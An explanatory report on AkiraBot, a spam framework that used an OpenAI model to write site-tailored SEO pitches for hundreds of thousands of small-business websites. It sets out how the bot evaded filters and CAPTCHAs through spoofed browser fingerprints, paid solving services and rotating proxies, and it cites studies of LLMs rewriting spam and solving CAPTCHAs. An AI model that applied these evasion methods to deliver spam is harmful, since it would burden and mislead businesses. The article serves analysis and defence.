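# AkiraBot: the website spam framework that used OpenAI's models

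## What SentinelLabs found and how it counted the sites

AkiraBot is a Python program that, from at least September 2024, sent advertisements to small and medium-sized businesses by filling in the contact forms on their websites or writing in their chat widgets. An OpenAI model wrote each message to suit the site receiving it. Alex Delamotte and Jim Walter described the program in *AkiraBot*, a report published on 9 April 2025 by SentinelLabs, the threat research team of the security company SentinelOne. By their count, the bot had targeted more than 400,000 websites and successfully spammed at least 80,000.

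The advertisements offered search engine optimization (SEO), work meant to raise a website's place in search results. The sellers used two names, Akira and ServiceWrap, and SentinelLabs named the bot after the first because it appeared repeatedly in the sellers' web addresses. The bot has no link to the Akira ransomware group. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web with SEO Spam* gives the price as about $30 a month. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Is Taking Spammers’ Money to Pollute the Internet at Unprecedented Scale* quotes a pitch sent to a candle company, in which "Megan", from the Akira Team, offers first-page rankings in Google, Yahoo and Bing, plus social media and video advertising, from $29.99.

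404 Media calls the service a scam, while SentinelLabs calls it "dubious" and "low-quality" and does not report having bought it. Even without a test purchase, the promise of a first-page ranking looks suspect. *Do you need an SEO?*, Google's advice page for website owners, warns that nobody can guarantee a number one ranking and that Google does not accept money to rank sites. A first-page ranking is a weaker promise than first place, but a seller who has never worked on the site can't credibly promise either. The page also tells owners to distrust SEO firms that send unsolicited messages, and says Google has received them too, including one claiming that google.com was missing from most of the major search engines.

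AkiraBot generated its messages with a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes text in response to a written instruction, or prompt. OpenAI runs this model on its own computers, so a program that uses it must supply an API key, a secret code that identifies a customer's software to a paid online service. An open-weight model needs no such key, because anyone can download its files and run them without the developer's supervision. OpenAI disabled AkiraBot's key after SentinelLabs shared its findings. The bot also had to get past CAPTCHAs, which are tests or background checks meant to tell human visitors from programs. Some websites also examine a visitor's browser fingerprint, the set of technical traits by which a site recognises a browser or detects an automated one, and the bot had to get past these checks too. It sent its traffic through a proxy service, which relays traffic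 so that it appears to come from other internet addresses.

### The archives

SentinelLabs had copies of the tool itself, which most spam researchers lack. It found archives of the bot's scripts and logs, with files dated from September 2024 onward, and its appendix lists checksums for 36 of them. SentinelLabs does not explain where the archives came from, so readers cannot tell how much of the operation they cover. The program could also be older than September 2024, since that is only the earliest file date in the material SentinelLabs had.

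The archives' main folders have thirteen different names, among them "wixbot", "override" and "WORKING_FOLDER", but every version contained one of the same two OpenAI API keys, the same login for the proxy service and the same test websites. SentinelLabs takes the shared login as a sign that one actor was behind all of them. That seems a fair inference. Shared code alone would prove little, since spammers often copy and resell code, but anyone who passes on a working API key or proxy login lets someone else spend their money. The actor could still be more than one person. Most of the logs come from a Windows account named "Administrator", probably on rented servers, but the archive named "GoDaddy" also has traces of an account named "Usuario", Spanish for "user", which could point to a second team member or just a second computer.

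The program is named "Shopbot" in the oldest archive, most likely because it targeted online shops built with Shopify. Later versions also targeted sites made with GoDaddy and Wix, and then contact forms in general, including those on Squarespace sites. Small firms use these services to build sites without hiring a programmer. The first versions sent messages only through contact forms, while newer ones also used chat widgets, including those of Reamaze, which supplies customer-support chat to businesses. The operator used a control window to choose target lists, set how many sites to process at once and view the success figures. Two versions also posted progress reports to a Telegram channel.

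The advertising is older than any of the archives. SentinelLabs shows a spam comment from 2023 next to text from the bot's template file. Delamotte told The Hacker News, a security news site, that the team believed the actor had "used more static content until September 2024", the date of the earliest tools that include an LLM. The spam business had therefore been running for at least most of a year, and probably longer, before it added an LLM.

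HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, also published a brief analysis of AkiraBot, *Understanding AkiraBot* (Kaye, 2025). Kaye's account of what the bot does matches SentinelLabs's on the main points. SentinelLabs calls the framework sophisticated compared with typical spam tools, while Kaye found it less sophisticated than many of the bots her team regularly encounters. Both can be true, since ordinary spam tools are simple and a company that specializes in bots sees more advanced ones. HUMAN Security published no count of websites, so the figures come only from SentinelLabs.

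### Three counts and two success rates

All the numbers come from the bot's own logs. A *targeted site* is a unique web domain in the bot's submission logs. A *logged success* is a domain that the bot logged as successfully spammed.

In the January 2025 archives, SentinelLabs found more than 80,000 successes logged in the submission log. Separate files in the same archives listed about 11,000 domains where the bot had failed, including failures from earlier runs. SentinelLabs pooled the submission logs from every archive, removed the duplicates and counted more than 420,000 targeted sites.

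It is tempting to turn these into a success rate, and there are two ways to do it:

- 80,000 ÷ (80,000 + 11,000) ≈ 88%
- 80,000 ÷ 420,000 ≈ 19%

If the first figure is right, the bot got through almost everywhere it tried, but if the second is right, website defences stopped it four times out of five. How worried to be about AkiraBot depends on which is correct.

Much of the press reported the low figure or used wording that implies it. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelLabs exposes AkiraBot spam tool powered by OpenAI-generated messages* (2025) reports that the bot succeeded on at least 80,000 "of more than 400,000 websites scanned", and SC Media's *Sweeping SMB site targeting conducted by novel AkiraBot spamming tool* gives the share as at least a fifth of the targets. But the 80,000 comes from the January archives alone, while the 420,000 comes from all of them. SentinelLabs published no outcome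 for the remaining 340,000 or so domains, and the rate is 19% only if the bot failed on every one. That is hard to believe, because the January archives recorded only 11,000 failures.

The 88% success rate is at least based on files from the same archives. But it depends on the bot having logged all its failures, and programs like this often crash halfway through a list, or skip a site where they find no form, without recording it. Those missing failures would make the rate too high. Failures left over from earlier runs may make it too low, if the matching successes are in another log.

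It is also unclear whether the submission log includes failed attempts. SentinelLabs describes it as a record of the bot's progress and mentions the failure files separately. If failures went only into those files, most of the 420,000 domains could be successes, and 80,000 would be a severe undercount. But The Hacker News reports that the log includes both successful and failed attempts. In that case, an unknown share of the 420,000 domains are failures, and the January log may contain failures beyond the 11,000. A breakdown of the pooled logs by outcome would settle the question, but SentinelLabs did not give one. Its figure of "at least 80,000" is best read as a minimum number of logged successes, not as the basis for a success rate.

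The period covered is also slightly unclear. In April 2025, SentinelLabs reported 80,000 sites "since September 2024", which suggests a period of seven months. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered AkiraBot Evades CAPTCHA to Spam 80,000 Websites* dates the figure to January 2025, in line with the archives it came from, and TechSpot accordingly gives the period as four months. If the January log goes back to September, the bot recorded between 500 and 700 new successes a day.

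A logged success means only that the program registered its message as sent. SentinelLabs does not describe the test the program applied, and a website can confirm that it received a message and then put it in a junk folder. Reamaze, for example, offers its customers a spam filter for chats. Even a message that reached an inbox may have gone unread. The number of domains can also differ from the number of businesses or messages, since one firm can own several domains and the bot could write to a site more than once.

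Some of the spam certainly arrived. Search engines had indexed messages that the bot left on public pages, and people complained about the spam in reviews of the two services. But nobody has published a figure for how many owners read a message, how many signed up or how much money they lost. Most recipients presumably lost a minute deleting an advertisement. The greater concern is the people who paid $30 a month, and there could be a dozen of them or several thousand.

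### The operators

SentinelLabs lists 34 domains that the operation used to sell its services. The messages rotated among them, probably so that a filter could not stop the spam by blocking one domain. SentinelLabs traces the oldest to January 2022, when it was registered on an IP address in Germany, and its record did not change until March 2023. The next oldest dates from April 2024 and pointed to an IP address in Cyprus belonging to the hosting company Hostinger. These locations are weak evidence about the owner, since anyone can rent hosting in either country from anywhere.

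All the reporting scripts that SentinelLabs examined contained the same Telegram credentials, which led to a bot account with the display name "Shadow / hts". The shared credentials are another reason to think that the versions belong together. The name is almost useless for identifying a person, because Telegram users choose their own display names.

On Trustpilot, a site where customers rate companies, both Akira and ServiceWrap had many five-star reviews and occasional one-star reviews from people who called the service a scam or had received its spam. SentinelLabs noticed that the five-star reviewers tended to have only one earlier review, posted one to five days before. Their reviews had very similar themes but always different wording, which is roughly what one would expect from an LLM asked for the same review many times. SentinelLabs suspects that the actor generated some of them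 but says it is difficult to be certain.

The hosting links are the most dramatic part of the evidence, but also the weakest. A mail address under one of the ServiceWrap domains briefly pointed to a host run by a company called Bodis. SentinelLabs associates that host with malicious activities, including a 2023 malicious advertising campaign, and mentions that it was contacted by Windows programs that scanners flag as banking trojans (programs that steal bank logins). It also found that a digital marketing firm's website had links and a mail record pointing to the same host. Listed together, these connections suggest a criminal network that includes a marketing company.

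They suggest much less given that Bodis is a domain parking company, as Dynadot's *Bodis Makes It Easy to Park & Sell Domains on the Same Platform* describes it. Owners of unused domains point them at the company's servers, which show advertisements to visitors, and the owners earn a little from the clicks. Domains with nothing else in common therefore end up on the same host. cside's *36bet.biz*, a technical record from July 2025, shows one such domain pointing to the same Bodis host. Its registration had just expired, and it does not appear on SentinelLabs's list.

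Parked domains also commonly have a bad reputation. Infoblox, a company that specialises in the internet's address system, found in large-scale experiments that more than 90% of visits to parked domains led to scams, malware or other unwanted content. Advertisers supplied that content, often after the visitor's click had been resold several times, and Infoblox stresses how difficult this makes attribution. A ServiceWrap address spending a short time on a parking host is therefore about what one would expect from people who buy domains in bulk and use them in turn. It does not connect them to the trojans, or the marketing firm to them.

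Nobody has publicly identified the people behind AkiraBot. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1365* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, still lists both the developers and the operators as unknown. The editors created the entry on 8 February 2026, ten months after the SentinelLabs report came out, and dated the incident to 1 September 2024. Its sources are the SentinelLabs report and three news stories about it.

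## How the spam messages were written

AkiraBot started with a generic template for its sales pitch. For each site on its target list, the program downloaded the page, extracted the text with BeautifulSoup, a free Python library, and reduced that text to a keyword for the business. It then prompted gpt-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, to fill in the template with the site's name and the keyword. A standing instruction described the model as a helpful assistant that generates marketing messages. According to SentinelLabs, the finished pitch included a brief description of the site, which made it look as though someone had picked out that business.

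For an invented shop called Fern & Kettle, which sells loose-leaf tea and mends old teapots, the target list supplies the name and the shop's front page supplies the details of its business. A template line about helping a business reach more customers might become "Fern & Kettle's loose-leaf teas and mended teapots deserve to be easier to find online." Office software has been putting names into form letters for decades, but before LLMs, it took a person to turn a page about teapots, roofing or dog grooming into a phrase that fit the sentence.

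An LLM also tends to answer the same request in different words each time, so the rest of the pitch could vary too, but it is hard to tell how much it did. SentinelLabs calls the content of each message unique, though unique messages can still share most of their sentences. It shows some logged examples, but the bot's log only sometimes included the message text, and SentinelLabs did not publish a measure of how similar the messages were.

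The Akira spam of 2023 used fixed text. SentinelLabs's comparison of it with the bot's template file suggests that the operators kept their old form letter and gave it to the LLM. The sales pitch stayed much the same, but the LLM reworded it and added the description. Fixed text could also get through, since some of the old spam ended up on public web pages.

### Repeated text and spam filters

The simplest way to filter text is to block copies of messages that people have already reported. The filter stores the wording of each reported message, or a short code computed from it, and checks new messages for a match. Looser versions also block messages that share long runs of words with a known one. This works very well against a form letter, because one report protects everyone else, but a report doesn't protect anyone if every message is different.

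Other filters score each word by how often it has appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail. A friendly remark about teapots probably helps a message get past these filters too, because it adds words that aren't typical of spam to what would otherwise be all sales talk.

But matching messages against each other only works for someone who sees many of them. The owner of Fern & Kettle might get one or two Akira pitches, and would have nothing to compare the first with. So unique text helps mostly against companies that can compare messages across thousands of sites, such as Wix, or Reamaze with its chat widgets. SentinelLabs does not report how those companies filtered messages, or whether AkiraBot's old template had stopped getting past them.

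The links varied far less than the wording. If each of the 420,000 targeted sites had received one message, each of the 34 sales domains would have appeared in about 12,000 messages on average. SentinelLabs therefore calls the domains the easiest thing to block. The operators could register more, so a blocklist would lag somewhat behind. A filter can also look at the sender's behaviour, since few genuine customers contact hundreds of unrelated businesses in a day. The bot's proxies made that pattern harder to see, however.

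However the LLM phrased it, every message also made the same offer, to raise a site in the search results for a monthly fee, and another LLM can recognise that. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure and security company, already uses LLMs to sort email by type, including malicious mail that imitates a sales approach. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms. That test covered phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or money. SEO pitches are harder to judge because some businesses want to hear from marketing firms, and a filter that blocks every sales message will sometimes block a useful supplier.

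### Did the LLM help?

SentinelLabs wrote that LLM-generated content "likely helps" the messages bypass spam filters. Press reports were often less cautious. TechSpot reported that the operation had "successfully bypassed spam detection filters". Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism that the customized messages got around filters "at least part of the time". This is closer to the evidence but still goes beyond it, because a message logged as a success could still have gone to a junk folder.

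Nobody has published a proper test, which would mean sending the old template to half of the sites and the LLM's version to the other half, then checking how many of each reached an inbox. The operators might have had enough data for a rough comparison if they kept records from 2023, but SentinelLabs's archives begin in September 2024. The best available evidence comes from experiments with email.

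Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, started with spam that SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, had correctly caught. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the emails to sound less aggressive and less like spam, then ran them through the filter again. When the emails had only a few basic headers (the technical lines that record where an email came from and how it travelled), 101 of 137 got through, or 73.7%. When they had nearly all of their original headers, only 107 of 1,135 did, or 9.4%. Swapping single spam-like words for milder ones was less effective than rewriting whole passages, with a success rate of at most 0.4%.

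The 73.7% is less alarming than it looks, because SpamAssassin in its default setup caught very little spam by its text even before any rewriting. Josten and Weis first sent 2,091 unaltered spam emails with basic headers through the filter, and 1,902 (91%) passed. The rewriting test used the few emails that the filter still caught by their text. The emails were also almost 20 years old.

It isn't obvious which of the two results applies better to AkiraBot. When a contact form forwards a message to the owner by email, the email usually comes from the website's own system, so its headers describe the website and not the spammer. A filter on the owner's inbox would have to rely on the text and the link, much as SpamAssassin did with the basic headers. But the company that runs the form can see the type of browser and the internet address the message came from, and can act on that information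 before forwarding the message.

In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested filters, including two commercial ones, Gmail's and Proofpoint's, on 600 phishing emails and 600 legitimate ones. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o rephrase the phishing emails, first from an instruction alone and then with three worked examples. The table gives the share of all emails that each filter classified correctly.

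| Filter | Original emails | Rephrased from an instruction | Rephrased with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 96.8% | 94.3% | 88.0% |
| Proofpoint | 96.2% | 92.7% | 88.6% |
| SpamAssassin | 95.8% | 93.3% | 86.5% |

These figures understate the effect because half of the emails were legitimate and were not rephrased. The fall in Gmail's accuracy from 96.8% to 88.0% amounts to about 106 more mistakes. If these were all missed phishing emails, they would make up nearly 18% of the 600 phishing emails. On a different set of 800 emails, mostly financial scams, Gmail's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 92.3% with the plain instruction, and the worked examples made almost no further difference.

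So rewriting helps spam get through, but filters still catch most of it. AkiraBot may have gained even less than these tests suggest, because Afane and colleagues asked the model for text that would get past detectors and told it to drop urgent language and mentions of money. SentinelLabs describes AkiraBot's prompt as a request for marketing, and at least one of the bot's pitches included the price. Training can also improve filters. When Afane and colleagues trained three simple text classifiers on LLM-rephrased emails, the classifiers' accuracy on such emails rose by 10% to 13%, and the best one reached 94.4%.

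The operators may have cared more about getting people to read the messages than about evading spam filters. A shop owner might keep reading after a sentence about teapots, but would throw away a form letter. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect during phishing training at a university, with about 7,700 participants. Their system searched the web for each person's email address and extracted the text of the top pages with BeautifulSoup, which AkiraBot also used. LLMs then summarised the text into a profile and wrote an email based on it. People clicked on 10.0% of these emails, compared with 3.9% of generic ones and 24.2% of those personalised by humans.

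The generic emails did about equally badly whether a human or an LLM had written them. Using information about the recipient improved the results, while fluent prose alone added little. That fits AkiraBot's design, which focused on reading the site. But AkiraBot's only information about the recipient was what the business sold, and clicking a link in what looks like a work email is a much smaller step than paying a stranger $30 a month. I expect personalization helped AkiraBot's sales less than it helped the clicks in this experiment, though no sales figures exist to check this.

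### What the text cost

OpenAI charges by the token, a piece of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), the announcement of the model, gives a price of 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. Nobody has published AkiraBot's bill, so this illustration assumes 1,000 input tokens (the page text, the template and the instructions) and 200 output tokens, a message of about 150 words.

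- Input: 1,000 × $0.15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00015
- Output: 200 × $0.60 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00012
- One message: $0.00027
- 420,000 messages: about $113

Four customers paying for one month would cover that. The estimate depends mostly on how much of each page the bot sent to the model. With 10,000 tokens of input per site, the total would be about $680, which 23 customers would cover. The CAPTCHA-solving services and proxies cost extra.

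At one minute per message, a person would need 7,000 hours to write 420,000 messages, or about three and a half years of full-time work, which is impractical for selling a $30 subscription. The realistic alternative to the LLM was the old template, which cost nothing, so the LLM paid for itself if it brought in about four extra customers across the whole campaign. The operators therefore had reason to use it even if they doubted that it helped much, and their continued use is only weak evidence that it worked.

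More thorough personalisation costs more. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of theirs at about $0.03 per email, roughly a hundred times the figure above. At that rate, 420,000 messages would cost $12,600.

Prices for small models have since fallen slightly, but saving $50 or so would hardly change anyone's decision to send spam. LLM Reference's *OpenAI API Models* still listed gpt-4o-mini at its original price on 5 November 2026. GPT-5 Nano, at 5 cents for input and 40 cents for output, would reduce the $113 to about $55, and the newer GPT-6 Luna, at 10 and 50 cents, would reduce it to $84. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* notes that OpenAI halves its standard rates for work sent in batches, which a spammer could use if the messages weren't urgent.

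Filtering spam with an LLM is about as cheap. Having the model read a 200-token message and 100 tokens of instructions, then answer in a word or two, costs about $0.00005 at gpt-4o-mini's price. That is a fifth of the cost of writing the message, but the defender also has to pay to check genuine messages.

### LLM-written spam in email

At these prices almost any spammer can afford an LLM, and many were using one by the time SentinelLabs published its report. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) estimated that LLMs had generated at least 51% of the spam in its data by April 2025. The researchers, from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda, studied hundreds of thousands of unwanted emails sent from February 2022 onward. The share was only 14% for business email compromise, in which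 a scammer typically asks a senior employee for a money transfer. Those scams depend more on precision than volume, so scammers gain less from cheap text.

Any such estimate is difficult because nobody knows for certain whether a person or an LLM wrote a given email. Hao and colleagues used the date to get around this. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they assumed that humans had written practically all earlier emails, and if a detector flagged one of those, they counted it as a false alarm. They checked three detectors this way, also tested them on emails they had generated with LLMs, and took the 51% from the most precise one.

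This is a good design, but it measures false alarms only on spam from 2022. If human spammers have changed their style since then, the detector could make more mistakes on newer mail without anyone noticing. AI-text detectors generally have a poor record, and a study by Traynor and co-authors found commercial ones "poorly suited" to academic or other high-stakes uses (University of Florida, 2026). Errors do less harm here than when a university accuses a student, because the researchers are estimating a share across a huge sample and know roughly how often the detector errs. The rise since 2022 is probably real, but the exact figure of 51% is less certain.

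The study can't show that LLMs help spam get past filters, because it included only emails that Barracuda had already detected. If LLM-written spam evaded detection more often than other spam, the sample would contain too little of it and the true share would be above 51%. If it was detected more often, the true share would be lower.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the LLM-written emails were more formal than human-written ones, had fewer grammatical errors and conveyed no more urgency. It says that this polish "likely" helps them get past detection, the same hedge that SentinelLabs used. Some commentary on the study is less careful. In *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025), Hao says that attackers are using AI primarily "to evade spam filters and to reduce grammatical errors and typos", but the researchers inferred those motives from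 the emails themselves.

Barracuda also shows two spam emails that look like rewordings of one another, and suggests that attackers are testing which version gets past defences and draws more clicks. AkiraBot also reworded a template, but it read each target's website first. Neither Barracuda nor the researchers say how much of the 51% involved that kind of tailoring. Barracuda (2026) was still citing the 51% estimate in February 2026, but it dates from April 2025, and the share could easily have risen since.

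## How the messages got past CAPTCHAs and traffic checks

The message about Fern & Kettle's teapots costs a fraction of a cent to write, but it is worthless unless the shop's website accepts it. Browser checks, CAPTCHAs and blocks on suspicious internet addresses can stop it, and a chat widget also requires a current session. AkiraBot had a component to deal with each of these. According to SentinelLabs, AkiraBot's developer put significant effort into getting past CAPTCHAs especially.

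### The browser fingerprint

Bots often use a headless browser, which runs without a visible window. It usually runs on a bare server, so it tends to differ from a customer's browser in small ways that a website can detect. For example, it may have few fonts, no text-to-speech voices or an unusual way of drawing graphics.

While the page was loading, AkiraBot changed the traits its browser reported to the site, so that it looked like an ordinary customer's computer. SentinelLabs lists sound, graphics, fonts, browser type, operating system, hardware, languages, memory and time zone among the values it altered. Checking these traits is a weak defense because the site learns them from the browser, and whoever controls the browser can change what it reports.

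But changing so many traits without creating contradictions is hard. A browser that reports running on an iPhone shouldn't also report a desktop graphics card. *FP-Inconsistent*, a study of bots that evade detection, turned contradictions in fingerprints into detection rules. The rules cut the requests that evaded two commercial detectors by 48% and 45%, so slightly more than half of those requests still got through. Nobody has published a test of such rules on AkiraBot.

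### CAPTCHAs and solving services

AkiraBot targeted two widely used CAPTCHA services, hCaptcha and Google's reCAPTCHA. Both load a script on the page that collects information about the visitor's browser and behaviour. If nothing looks suspicious, the visitor may see only a checkbox, or nothing. Otherwise the service shows a puzzle, such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus. A visitor who passes gets a token, a short-lived code that the website checks with the service before it accepts the form.

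When the altered fingerprint wasn't enough, AkiraBot fell back on three paid solving services, Capsolver, FastCaptcha and NextCaptcha. A solving service passes the CAPTCHA for a customer and hands over the resulting token. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (Paul, Hossen and Hei, 2026) explains that websites accept these tokens because existing CAPTCHAs do not tie a token to the browser where the test was passed. The token shows only that someone passed the test. Tracking mouse movements more closely doesn't help if the movements the CAPTCHA provider tracks are the solver's.

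CAPTCHA-solving services have existed for more than a decade, and many pay people in poor countries to solve the puzzles. In *How Secure is Your Website?*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested five of these services, including Capsolver, against the main types of CAPTCHA every five minutes for a day. Success rates reached 90% in most cases, and solving an image puzzle normally took 20 to 40 seconds. Setting hCaptcha to a higher difficulty made little difference.

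Capsolver advertised that it used only AI and machine learning, while the other four services advertised human workers. Jin and colleagues believed Capsolver's claim because its answers were mostly the fastest and the most regular. It solved most types of CAPTCHA more than 80% of the time. It was also the cheapest, at $0.60 per thousand CAPTCHAs for hCaptcha and $0.80 for reCAPTCHA v2, the version with image puzzles. The other four charged between $0.95 and $2.99 for the same work.

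Those are list prices from 2023, but they seem to have changed little. Paul and colleagues describe prices at human-staffed services as stable at $1 to $4 per thousand. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give a higher range, equivalent to $5 to $20 per thousand, but they took it from earlier measurements, so the price lists are better evidence.

Using the earlier estimate for the text, the costs per thousand messages compare as follows:

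- Writing the text: $0.27
- Solving the CAPTCHAs with Capsolver: $0.60 to $0.80
- Solving them with a human-staffed service: $1 to $4

So getting a message through a CAPTCHA cost at least twice as much as writing it. If all 420,000 targeted sites had required one Capsolver solution each, the solutions would have cost $252 to $336, compared with about $113 for the text. The actual cost was probably lower because the solving services were only a fallback and some forms have no CAPTCHA, although failed attempts would have added to it.

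Even at $0.80 for solving CAPTCHAs and $0.27 for writing per 1,000 messages, one customer's $30 payment for one month would cover about 28,000 messages, before the cost of proxies. CAPTCHAs raise the cost of spam slightly, but not nearly enough to stop this business.

### Chat sessions and proxies

Reamaze's chat widget uses tokens too. AkiraBot periodically ran a browser in the background to refresh them, which kept its chat sessions valid. Session tokens can help a chat service reject stale or invented requests, but they don't show that a visitor is human, because a program can also load the page and get one.

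A website or its hosting company can also block an internet address that sends too many messages or has a bad reputation. Every archive that SentinelLabs analysed used SmartProxy, a proxy service with addresses in data centres, on mobile networks and in people's homes. If the bot spread 600 messages a day over 100 addresses, each address would send only six. Home addresses are especially awkward to block because real customers use them too, and Kaye calls them a persistent challenge for defenders.

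Some versions could also switch addresses through a second proxy service when they retried a CAPTCHA, though the author had disabled this feature in others. SmartProxy appears to operate legally and, like similar services, is generally marketed to advertisers, but criminals also use it. SentinelLabs points to leaked messages from the Black Basta ransomware gang in which members exchanged SmartProxy logins.

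### How sophisticated was the bot?

SentinelLabs considered AkiraBot more sophisticated than Kaye did, citing its modular design and its several ways of evading CAPTCHAs and network checks. Kaye, writing for HUMAN Security's Satori team on 14 April 2025, reported that the bot used well-known programming libraries without customizing them, which makes its traffic easier to recognise. It ran Selenium, a common tool for automating browsers, with default settings and did nothing to hide it. Most of its requests also carried generic headers, the lines in which a browser identifies itself to a website.

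The two accounts differ on how widely the bot used browser automation. Kaye says it used Selenium only against Reamaze. SentinelLabs describes Selenium as part of the component that altered the browser fingerprint on targeted websites, which is hard to reconcile with a bot that made no effort to disguise its automation. Kaye's team and SentinelLabs may have examined different versions. One of SentinelLabs's archives was named "fingerprints-server", and Kaye does not say which version her team "briefly analyzed".

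Kaye's article also promotes HUMAN's bot detection products, so it may make detection sound easier than it is. But her technical observations are specific, and anyone with the files could check them. Still, a small tea shop is unlikely to have specialist bot detection. AkiraBot only had to beat the defences that small businesses use, and its log of successes suggests that it often did.

Kaye's most important finding is that her team saw no evidence that the bot used the LLM to solve CAPTCHAs, generate web requests or evade detection software. They also had no evidence that AI had written the bot's code, but I'd put less weight on that, because AI-written code can look much like anyone else's. A program that used an LLM to solve CAPTCHAs, however, would need instructions for doing so, and those should be visible in its files. SentinelLabs had many versions of the bot, and the only use of the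 LLM it describes is writing messages.

SiliconANGLE reported that the bot used "visual solvers" that could adapt to different styles of CAPTCHA, but SentinelLabs mentions only the altered fingerprints, repeated attempts and outside services. Capsolver's software may well have used machine learning, but it was a cheap service that any spammer could buy, with or without an LLM. In AkiraBot, the LLM wrote the text, and ordinary tools and paid services delivered it, as they could have delivered the old form letter.

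### Can AI models solve CAPTCHAs themselves?

That division of labour could change if general AI models became good enough at CAPTCHAs to replace the solving services. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 26 types of real-world puzzle, including the two families that AkiraBot faced. They also trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-VL, on CAPTCHAs they generated.

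| Model | reCAPTCHA v2 solved | hCaptcha solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 36% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B after CAPTCHA training | 74% | 63% |

The result for the trained model matters most for spam, because nobody can cut off a spammer's access to a model that runs on their own computer. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result for a much smaller open-weight model. Training raised its success rate across 20 types of puzzle from 11% to 72%, compared with 69% for the best of three commercial models and 94% for humans. Much of the improvement came from submitting more answers, since before training the model had answered only about a fifth of the puzzles.

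Another system combined a small image detector with an open-weight model and solved 85.4% of puzzles across 16 types, according to an abstract quoted in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026). The detector learned from the larger model's answers, so it recovered each time the researchers altered the images to defeat it.

AI models still fail some kinds of CAPTCHA. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026), by Schneier, quotes an account of a powerful Claude model that deliberated over an odd-one-out puzzle until it expired, though that is a single transcript. Wang and colleagues found that models struggled to count dice or click an exact spot. By redesigning one easy puzzle, they cut the success rate of leading models from over 95% to zero. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) reports new puzzles that humans solved 98.8% of the time and that held off every AI agent tested. Newer models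 have come out since these tests, so such puzzles may not stay hard for long.

Price would have been a better reason for AkiraBot's operators to avoid using an LLM to solve CAPTCHAs. Wang and colleagues put the expected cost of a solution at under 10 cents for the easier puzzles. Ten cents is 125 times what Capsolver charged for reCAPTCHA v2. Small open-weight models could narrow the gap considerably, but CAPTCHA-solving services already charge less than a tenth of a cent per solution.

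### Defences that don't depend on the wording

Blocking the sales domains works best when a company such as Wix does it for all its customers' sites at once. Rate limits also work better across many sites, because a limit on one shop's contact form doesn't stop a bot that writes to each shop once. A hosting company can count messages across thousands of shops and group visits by shared technical traits as well as by address, which makes proxies less useful. Limiting the number of CAPTCHA attempts helps less. If a solver succeeds 77% of the time and each try is independent, it has an almost 99% chance of getting through within three tries (1 − 0.23³).

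Behavioural checks look at how a visitor uses the page. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, describes automated mouse movement as economical and purposeful, whereas a person's movement wanders and backtracks. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder such checks make CAPTCHAs for AI models. On eight types of puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 88% of the time when only the answer counted, but 23.8% when its clicks and drags also had to fit the way the puzzle should be solved. The best model under the stricter rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45%. These checks were simulated, and a developer could train a model to pass them.

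AkiraBot should have been easier to detect. If Kaye is right that it used browser automation only against Reamaze, most of its messages came with no mouse movements or keystrokes. But a site has to check for these on its own form. If it relies on the CAPTCHA provider to check, a solving service can supply a token from a session that looks human.

Paul and colleagues propose tying each token to the visitor's session and device, which would close that gap. Their system also requires a thermal camera, which very few visitors have, but tokens can be tied this way without one. They also warn that behavioural checks can invade privacy and wrongly flag people with motor impairments. For a small shop, turning away one real customer could easily be worse than having to delete a few advertisements.

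## OpenAI's response and what disabling a key can do

OpenAI could cut off the text its models generated for AkiraBot on every site at once by disabling the bot's API key, whereas website owners had to block messages one at a time. OpenAI disabled the key after SentinelLabs shared its research. In a statement that SentinelLabs published with its report, OpenAI said that "distributing output from our services for spam is against our policies" and that "the API key involved is disabled". It added that it was still investigating and would disable any associated assets.

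Some news reports went further than OpenAI's statement. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI-Generated Spam* (2025), OpenAI had already disabled the associated assets, which it had only promised to do. In Ars Technica's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* (2025), as reproduced by the security news service OODA Loop, Goodin writes that OpenAI "revoked the spammers' account". Al-Sibai also wrote that OpenAI disabled the account. Disabling a key does less than disabling an account, because a customer can have several keys on one account and the others keep working.

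SentinelLabs found two keys in the archives, but OpenAI's statement mentions only one. The operators may have stopped using the other key, OpenAI may have disabled it earlier for some other reason, or it may have kept working. Neither company has said what happened to it.

### The rule against spam

OpenAI prohibited spam throughout the campaign. A 2024 copy of its policies on the website WiredWhite forbids customers to "share output from our services to defraud, scam, spam" or harm people in other ways. In February 2025, two months before the AkiraBot report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) listed spam among the abuses OpenAI wanted to prevent. In July 2025, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) repeated the ban for users of ChatGPT agent, which can operate websites for them.

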